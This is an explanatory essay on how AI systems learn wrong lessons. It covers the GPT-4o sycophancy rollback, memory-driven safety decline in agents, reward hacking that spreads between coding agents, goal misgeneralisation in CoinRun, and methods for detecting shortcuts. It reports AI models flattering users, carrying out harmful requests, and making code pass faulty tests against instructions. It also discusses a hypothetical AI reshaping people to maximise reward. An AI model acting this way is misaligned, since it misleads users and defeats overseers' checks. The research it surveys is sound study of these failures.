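Developers can check for stability by training a new model on the data they have and seeing whether the new model does better. They usually cannot check for optimality this way, because they don't have the data that would have resulted from using a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

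Suppose a website predicts that a share θ of its visitors will click on a video, and that a higher prediction earns the video a better place on the page. The share who click is 0.2 + 0.6θ. If the website starts with a prediction of 90 per cent, 74 per cent of visitors click. It retrains on that result and predicts 74 per cent, and then 64 per cent click. With further retraining, the predictions approach 50 per cent, where the model is stable because exactly half of the visitors click.

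The penalty for each visitor is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. At 50 per cent, the average penalty is 0.25. If the website had predicted 100 per cent, 80 per cent of visitors would have clicked and the average penalty would have been 0.20. The stable prediction of 50 per cent has the highest average penalty of any prediction between 0 and 100 per cent, even though it matches the share of clicks exactly.

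The website could therefore reduce its errors by making its visitors more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A prediction of 100 per cent is mathematically optimal, but only because it pushes the video at everyone. The penalty does not measure whether that is good for the visitors.

Retraining is the usual response when data changes, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that it leads to a single stable model under certain conditions, mainly that the data does not shift too much when the model changes. But a stable model can still have learned a wrong lesson. Once all the patrols go to district B, every newly recorded crime is in B, as the software predicted, so it would score perfectly on a held-out test using those records.

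### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the reward signal for an update of GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

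The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users' ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, which often but not always means it helped. OpenAI published no comparison of training with and without the ratings, so we don't know how much they contributed. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

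The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive results. The user trial could not have settled the matter because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and so shared the flaw of the training data, as the second half of the tank photographs did.

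OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Use therefore exposed the mistake quickly, as Gwern's argument would suggest. But the correction came from people who judged the model's behaviour for themselves. Another round of training on the same ratings might well have made the model more sycophantic.

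### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent can also learn during use without further training. Many agents store notes about past tasks in a memory and retrieve the relevant ones when a new task arrives. The model's parameters stay the same, but its behaviour changes because the notes become part of its input.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent that stored its conversations and the ratings it received. They tested it every ten rounds, and it behaved well until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The rating was genuine and accurately recorded, but it measured the customer's satisfaction, not the company's interests.

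To test more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each paired with a new request. In one medical case, an agent whose memories favoured reassurance told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. The seven models never behaved unsafely without the memories, but did so in an average of 71.8 per cent of cases with them. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, these figures show how readily models follow a misleading record but do not measure how often one arises in practice.

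Memories of harmless work can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent complete three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4 per cent afterwards, when it was given its own notes.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in seven models that had stored experience only from harmless tasks. To check whether the longer input was the cause, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful tasks in a web browser.

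| Model | Without memories | With memories | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The agents' memories came from harmless tasks, which gave the agents no reason to refuse, so the memories all described how to get things done. Such a record fits the rule "always carry out the request" as well as it fits "carry out harmless requests". More harmless work cannot correct the first rule, because following it causes no mistakes on harmless tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated household, the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out rose early and never returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept getting worse.

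Lost caution accounted for only part of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent had previously failed only because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and it learned the right one from the memory. Such cases made up between 18 and 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17 per cent of the browser cases.

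Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks. Even with both kinds of example in the record, the agents did not reliably learn which requests to refuse.

Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not remove its effects. If the agent has already followed the rule and stored a record of what it did, it can infer the same rule from that record again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this process in *More Memory, Worse Agents* and call it *error reproduction*.

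Researchers compared two kinds of agents. Both wrote guidance for each task and kept records of their past attempts, but one kind then threw the guidance away, while the other kept it for later.

| Model and type of task | Tasks completed, guidance thrown away | Tasks completed, guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
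| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that stored rules can do harm, but it does not show that error reproduction was the cause. Rules might also do worse because they leave out details in the original records. The direct evidence for error reproduction is a statistical association between earlier and later rules. Memory was useful overall, despite the paper's title. Agents that kept both records and rules did better than a standard agent without a memory in eight of nine comparisons.

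Records of past attempts can also pass on errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested a driving agent that stored its own planned routes, which always differed somewhat from the best ones. When the researchers replaced the stored routes with correct ones, the agent did better, whichever method it used to choose what to store.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams often read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's mistake. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems with one visible test that required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to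 report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave each team a shared file showing what its members had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled programs that passed the visible tests "accepted" and the others "rejected". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the check accepts programs that pass the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

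In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The models differed widely. In a separate experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results may not apply to other models. Vaid also cites a study by another group in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

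Gwern's argument relies on correct labels, but here they gave only partial protection. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated themselves. Training on a correct label makes a model less likely to repeat the mistake, but a rejected cheat in a shared file still shows the next agent how to pass the test.

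Warnings from honest agents worked better before the cheat had been accepted. When the team's chat contained a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was labelled "accepted".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and no work carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. It reached only 12 per cent when they gave warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. But on the second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating by one agent does not always spread.

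The habit could also carry over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a second problem with an empty file, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so removing the conversation removed most of the effect. The effect could last longer if developers trained models on the accepted programs, but Vaid did not test this.

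## When the wrong lesson is a goal

Agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted went on to cheat on new problems. They had learned something closer to a goal (passing the check by any means) than a single trick. Yudkowsky told the tank story to warn about this kind of lesson in powerful AI systems that learn their goals from examples.

### From categories to goals

Yudkowsky was criticising a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their reward, so that the more powerful machines learned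 to do whatever made people happy.

In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky asked whether a machine trained to recognise smiles would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. His essay *Magical Categories*, from the same year, explains why examples cannot settle this. In the essay's example, the training data contains three human smiles with positive labels, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars with negative ones. The machine later encounters a smiley face the size of a molecule. Two rules fit every label, but one counts the tiny face as a smile and the other does not. The people who wrote the labels would reject the face because of what they want the machine to do, but none of their labels conveyed that.

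There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else. Each new label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no preference among rules would need a label for every possible picture. Real learners need far fewer because they prefer some rules to others, and this inductive bias determines how they classify the tiny face.

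This is the tank problem again, except that a tank detector receives whatever photographs people give it, while a machine rewarded for smiles can make things that its recogniser counts as smiles. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it might find it easier to fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The machine's own growing abilities cause the distribution shift, and tests run while it was weak would not reveal the problem.

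Yudkowsky also thought that a perfect smile recogniser would not be enough. A machine that counted only real human smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would have learned exactly what its designers taught it, but they would have mistakenly rewarded smiles when they wanted happiness.

### Hibbard's reply

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the scenario contradicted itself, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky was judging the general framework of reinforcement learning by the failures of one simple type of network.

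Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish the two faces, in the sense of noticing that they differ, but argued that classifying them requires deciding whether the difference matters. In a June 2006 email, Hibbard accepted this wording. He replied that people largely agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans when learning categories.

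Hibbard had already proposed something similar in 2004. In his newer design, the machine keeps learning what counts as happiness from the agreement of the people around it, and he now rejected his earlier, hard-wired version. Yudkowsky answered that this would only move the ambiguity, because the machine would have to learn what counts as agreement. It might, for example, count tiny speakers playing sounds of approval as agreement.

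Six years later, Hibbard found a different fault in his own proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) explained that the machine could increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. After that, he considered the argument about smiley faces moot. This fault does not require the machine to misclassify anything, since the modified people would really be satisfied. It is closer to Yudkowsky's example of permanent smiles than to his example of tiny faces.

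### Knowing a concept and acting on it

Language models have since provided evidence for Hibbard's side. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he called it overly pessimistic to doubt that machines could learn human values, because people learn each other's values through long, close contact. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing about what people value. One reader of *Magical Categories* tried the tiny faces on a language model, which rejected them as a human would. If training on human text makes a model strongly favour human categories, the number of other rules that would fit the labels hardly matters.

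This reply is strong for ordinary concepts but weaker for the tiny faces, because the argument about them has been online for years and the model's training data may include the answer.

The usual reply is that a system can represent a concept accurately while something else determines what it does. In the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one contributor imagines an AI that corrects its beliefs about what people want, although its goals have little to do with those beliefs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more everyday example of a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might represent her preference for video calls accurately and still book restaurants, or even try to persuade her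 to go.

Asking a model about the tiny faces cannot show which side is right, because a model guided by human values would reject them and so would one that had only learned to give answers people rate highly. A better test is to observe what models do when a concept they understand conflicts with something else in their training or situation.

Shao and colleagues found that misleading memories made the models they tested behave unsafely in most cases. When Vaid's agents saw that a cheat had been accepted, most copied it against their instructions, though Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model harmful on many subjects, probably does not erase the model's knowledge of what harm is. Current models evidently have the relevant concepts, but how far these guide their actions depends on the model, its later training and the situation.

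### CoinRun

The first experiments designed to show a system learning the wrong goal used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

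This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express it in terms of rewards. Let R be the intended reward, R′ some other reward, π the agent's behaviour, and π_R the behaviour that earns the most of R. Then the goal has misgeneralised if

in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

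in new conditions: π ≈ π_R′, which is no longer close to π_R

In CoinRun, R is a reward for reaching the coin and R′ could be a reward for moving right. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues stress that the agent need not represent the goal internally or want anything. They also require that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, perhaps after a little retraining. Otherwise, it might have failed because it lacked the ability.

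*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment does not distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not show how often this happens, which depends on the inductive bias.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent, which got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They suggest the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence.

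The researchers then trained more agents on levels in which a share of the coins were placed randomly. A share of just 2 per cent made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in the reward. If an agent that only goes right gets all the coins in the usual place and 55.5 per cent of the random ones, then at that 2 per cent share it misses about 0.9 per cent of the available reward (0.02 × 0.445).

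Variety helped less in a maze game, where the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the mouse continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. This is probably because going to the corner still brought the mouse near the cheese, whereas a coin near the start of a level contradicts the rule "go right".

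The CoinRun agent could also have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent had two parts, one that chose its actions and another, used to train the first, that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall and about the same with or without a coin in view, so the two parts had learned different wrong lessons. This is a small, concrete case of the rejoinder to Hibbard, since the part that chose actions did not steer the agent toward what the other part rated most highly.

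In another of their games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers switched to levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a version of this game and counted the keys agents carried. The counts suggested that low scores came from a wrong goal rather than a loss of skill.

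### An agent that followed the wrong guide

Langosco and colleagues set up their games to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a bot often accompanied it and visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

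The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. An agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, so this failure of ability lowered the score much less than skilfully pursuing the wrong goal did.

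### Language-model agents

Such a test is harder to run on a finished language model, because outsiders rarely know which goals its training failed to distinguish. Researchers can get around this by putting the examples in the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6, in which it first asked the user for the two unknown values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. The prompt told it to answer once it had all the values, but every example was also consistent with a rule of always asking a question first.

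Tests from 2025 and 2026 show a similar ambiguity in what agents learn from their own records. For example, the memories of harmless work that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe fit both the intended goal and the goal of carrying out every request. *The Memory Trap* (2026) also concerns language agents that overgeneralise from benign interactions. These are looser examples than CoinRun because the agents' parameters did not change and part of the rise in harmful behaviour came from better technique.

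Vaid's agents are harder to classify. Those that cheated again on a second problem may have generalised from the cheat to the goal of passing the check. But the check did accept cheats, so they could also have been responding correctly to a bad measure.

All these tasks were fairly short. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in longer tasks, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Developers can reward a model for each correct step of its reasoning as well as for its final answer. However, the evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics, and an agent could take every step correctly while still working towards the wrong goal.

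### Misspecified rewards

Gwern considers a misspecified reward, one that rewards the wrong behavior, more dangerous than faulty data. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a simulated robot that was rewarded for every moment its pancake was not on the floor, and learned to hurl the pancake into the air as hard as possible. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets circled around hitting them and never finished the race. No amount of data would correct these agents, because they were doing what they were rewarded for. Gwern adds that people think about where their data comes from but tend not to think about the consequences of the score they have chosen.

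The two problems are easy to distinguish in principle. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while it misbehaves, as the pancake robot did. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts the CoinRun result with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right, but not more accurate. Those systems did well on what the feedback rewarded.

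However, the same training can be an example of either misgeneralisation or misspecification. Suppose another programmer had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. The coin is at that end in every training level, so both programmers would give the same rewards at the same moments and produce the same agent. Its behaviour would be misgeneralisation for the programmer who rewarded the coin and misspecification for the one who rewarded the end of the level. The difference would matter only when they added levels with the coin elsewhere, which would teach the first programmer's agent to go for the coin and the second's to ignore it. Gwern is right that varied data helps only if the reward is correct in the new cases.

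Sometimes nobody knows whether the reward would have favoured a model's bad behaviour. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

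The distinction also becomes less clear when the reward is learned from examples, as in Hibbard's proposal and in much of the training of language models. A faulty reward can then be a wrong lesson that better data would correct. In another of Gwern's examples, a robot arm got its reward from a network trained to predict human judgements. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the target, so that it only appeared to be in the right place. Judgements based on a second camera would probably have helped. But more ratings from people who prefer flattery would not make a chatbot less sycophantic.

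Wrong goals also do not always correct themselves as harmlessly as Gwern's argument suggests. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. The reward was correct and the agent never stopped learning. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly all the trees, and it received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough of them standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down, and the data that would have corrected its mistake came too late for it to recover.

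There is also little evidence about which problem is more common. Gwern believes badly chosen scores are far more common than serious faults in data, but he supports this mainly with anecdotes, many from simulations. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, and they acknowledge that such examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. Gwern's claim that data cannot repair a wrong reward is well supported, at least when people write the reward by hand, but his claim that wrong rewards are the greater danger is still a judgement.

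## How a wrong lesson is found

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and discovered what their agent had learned. The test was easy to run, but someone first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. The agent would have earned an excellent score on a held-out test with the coin in its usual place.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with Clever Hans, a German horse of the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture. In one of his tests, people asked questions they did not know the answers to, and Hans usually got them wrong. Machine learning researchers now call a model's reliance on a shortcut a "Clever Hans effect". Pfungst's experiment was an early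 *stress test*, a test designed to reveal which rule a system uses as well as how often it is right.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test for learned models. One, the *subgroup test*, sorts the ordinary test examples by some feature and measures accuracy on each group. The researchers tried this on ten copies of a program that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers from which fine-tuning started. When they sorted about 4,000 test photographs by skin type, the copies differed more in accuracy on some types than they did overall. Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those for type IV, which had 798 photographs, but it could easily produce those for type II, which had 437.

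Only 109 of the photographs showed skin of type V. If a copy got 70 per cent of those right, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 2 for the 2,619 photographs of type III. A subgroup test is therefore least precise for the rarest groups in the data, which a model has also had the least chance to learn about. It also works only for features that somebody has recorded, so nobody could have sorted Dietterich's insect photographs by their bubbles before noticing the bubbles.

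A *shift test* measures performance on data that differs from the training data in a chosen way. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, partly from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually keep only one from each cluster. The 1,000 models differed only in which variant they used from each cluster. All of them did about equally well on British people, whose data they were trained on. Their performance varied far more on people classed as non-British, and a model's rank in one group only weakly predicted its rank in the other (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

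A lower score in a shift test shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The test also misses any shortcut that still works on the new data. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors probably kept part of their score on a second collection of X-rays because the positions of patients with and without COVID-19 differed in similar ways in both collections.

The most specific kind is the *contrastive test*, which changes one thing in a single example and compares the outputs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. They then had each version compare a short sentence about someone in a particular profession, such as a doctor out walking, with the same sentence about a woman and the same sentence about a man. The two ratings should be about equal if the model does not link the profession with either sex. For each model, the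 researchers correlated the difference between the ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models had learned the stereotype much more strongly than others. The ordinary test did not reveal this, because all 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on it.

A contrastive test covers only the features someone thought to change, and the change must not alter the right answer. The dispute over ink marks on skin lesions arose because people disagreed about whether adding ink alters the right answer. Pathak and colleagues add that writing realistic pairs takes a lot of manual work.

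These tests can target a shortcut only if someone already suspects it. Training several copies of a model and counting how often they disagree partly avoids this problem, because disagreement can be a warning sign even when nobody has a theory about its cause. In D'Amour and colleagues' work, pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 24.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Counting disagreements cannot reveal a shortcut that every copy has learned.

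### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Dietterich's group found the bubbles with a saliency map, also called a heatmap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, produced heatmaps with a method that works backwards from a model's output. It gives each point p of a picture x a share R_p of the model's score f(x), so that the shares add up to the whole:

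Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Researchers traced an older image classifier's scores back to parts of each picture. This was the classifier Gwern mentions, which recognised horses by a copyright mark. For some horse pictures, most of the score came from the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection's 9,963 photographs for years without noticing.

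A bright corner on a heatmap suggests, but doesn't prove, that a classifier relies on the tag there, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Removing the tag made the classifier much less likely to label a picture "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one with much care. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which makes a heatmap for every picture in a class and groups the heatmaps that resemble each other. A person then needs to look at only a few from each group. The horse pictures fell into four groups, in which the classifier relied on

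- the horse and its rider;
- the tag in upright pictures;
- the tag in wide pictures;
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

SpRAy also found a wrong lesson in the neural network that had used the right parts of the horse pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had missed the problem earlier, when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

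SpRAy can find a shortcut that nobody suspected, but a person still has to judge each group, because hurdles may be a reasonable clue to a horse in a sports archive but a poor one in a field. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), the method also struggled when the features were complex or when very few examples broke the shortcut. The second problem matters because a shortcut is strongest when almost nothing in the data contradicts it.

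### Whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts

Stories about heatmaps usually come from people who found something, so they don't show how often such methods work. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts themselves in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One task was estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

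They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to X-rays that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as flawed if the tag moved more than 85 per cent of these X-rays into the "before puberty" class, and as sound if no planted feature moved more than 10 per cent.

The study tested three types of explanation. Heatmaps mark the important parts of a picture. *Concept activation* measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. *Training-point ranking* estimates which training examples most influenced an answer.

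When the researchers knew about the tag and showed a flawed model a picture containing it, the heatmaps usually highlighted the tag. But the heatmaps of sound models often did too. The researchers scored heatmaps by how closely they matched an ideal one that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. In a task with dog breeds, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the flawed model and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the sound one. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model was using it. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, which has no outline for a heatmap to pick out.

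Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
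|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had the warning and used concept activation clearly rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user does not already know about the shortcut. But their table shows that, without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept activation rated the flawed model 3 and the sound one 4, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations seem to have made participants a little more doubtful, but not enough to stop a release.

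Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They added shortcuts to a dataset of simple shapes and trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models for each shortcut. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the flawed models using only their explanations. On new models, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 80 to 89 per cent with influential training examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

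This supports the claim about information, but it does not give an auditor a tool. The classifier learned from 70 models with the same planted flaw, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues call for new techniques that could use the information.

### Automatic searches in text and sound

For text, a computer can propose patterns that a model may wrongly learn. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels. The language model suggests surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system then runs every program on the data and keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

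A classifier may not use every pattern in the data, so the next stage tests whether it uses a particular one. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks each rewrite. In a sample of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. If the classifier's average probability for the label associated with the pattern clearly falls after the rewrites, the system concludes that the classifier was relying on the pattern.

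Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which Gururangan and colleagues had found telltale wording. UNMASK found ten patterns, including two that were already known, shared words and negation. The editing stage confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten. Neither model relied on it, so counting words in the data would have raised a false alarm.

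In tests on the sentiment of film reviews, the system again found patterns that predicted the label, but the editing stage confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise are part of what the task measures.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can express, so it would miss a writer's tone or a text's general topic. The rewriting also changes more than the targeted pattern, and the system often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

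Sound recordings need another approach, because a programmer cannot easily write a rule for "somebody laughs". To find the moments that influence a classifier's output, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, silenced short pieces of a recording in many combinations and measured how the output changed. As an illustration, they planted coughs in recordings of happy speech, which raised the AUC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943, and then looked at which moments the method marked.

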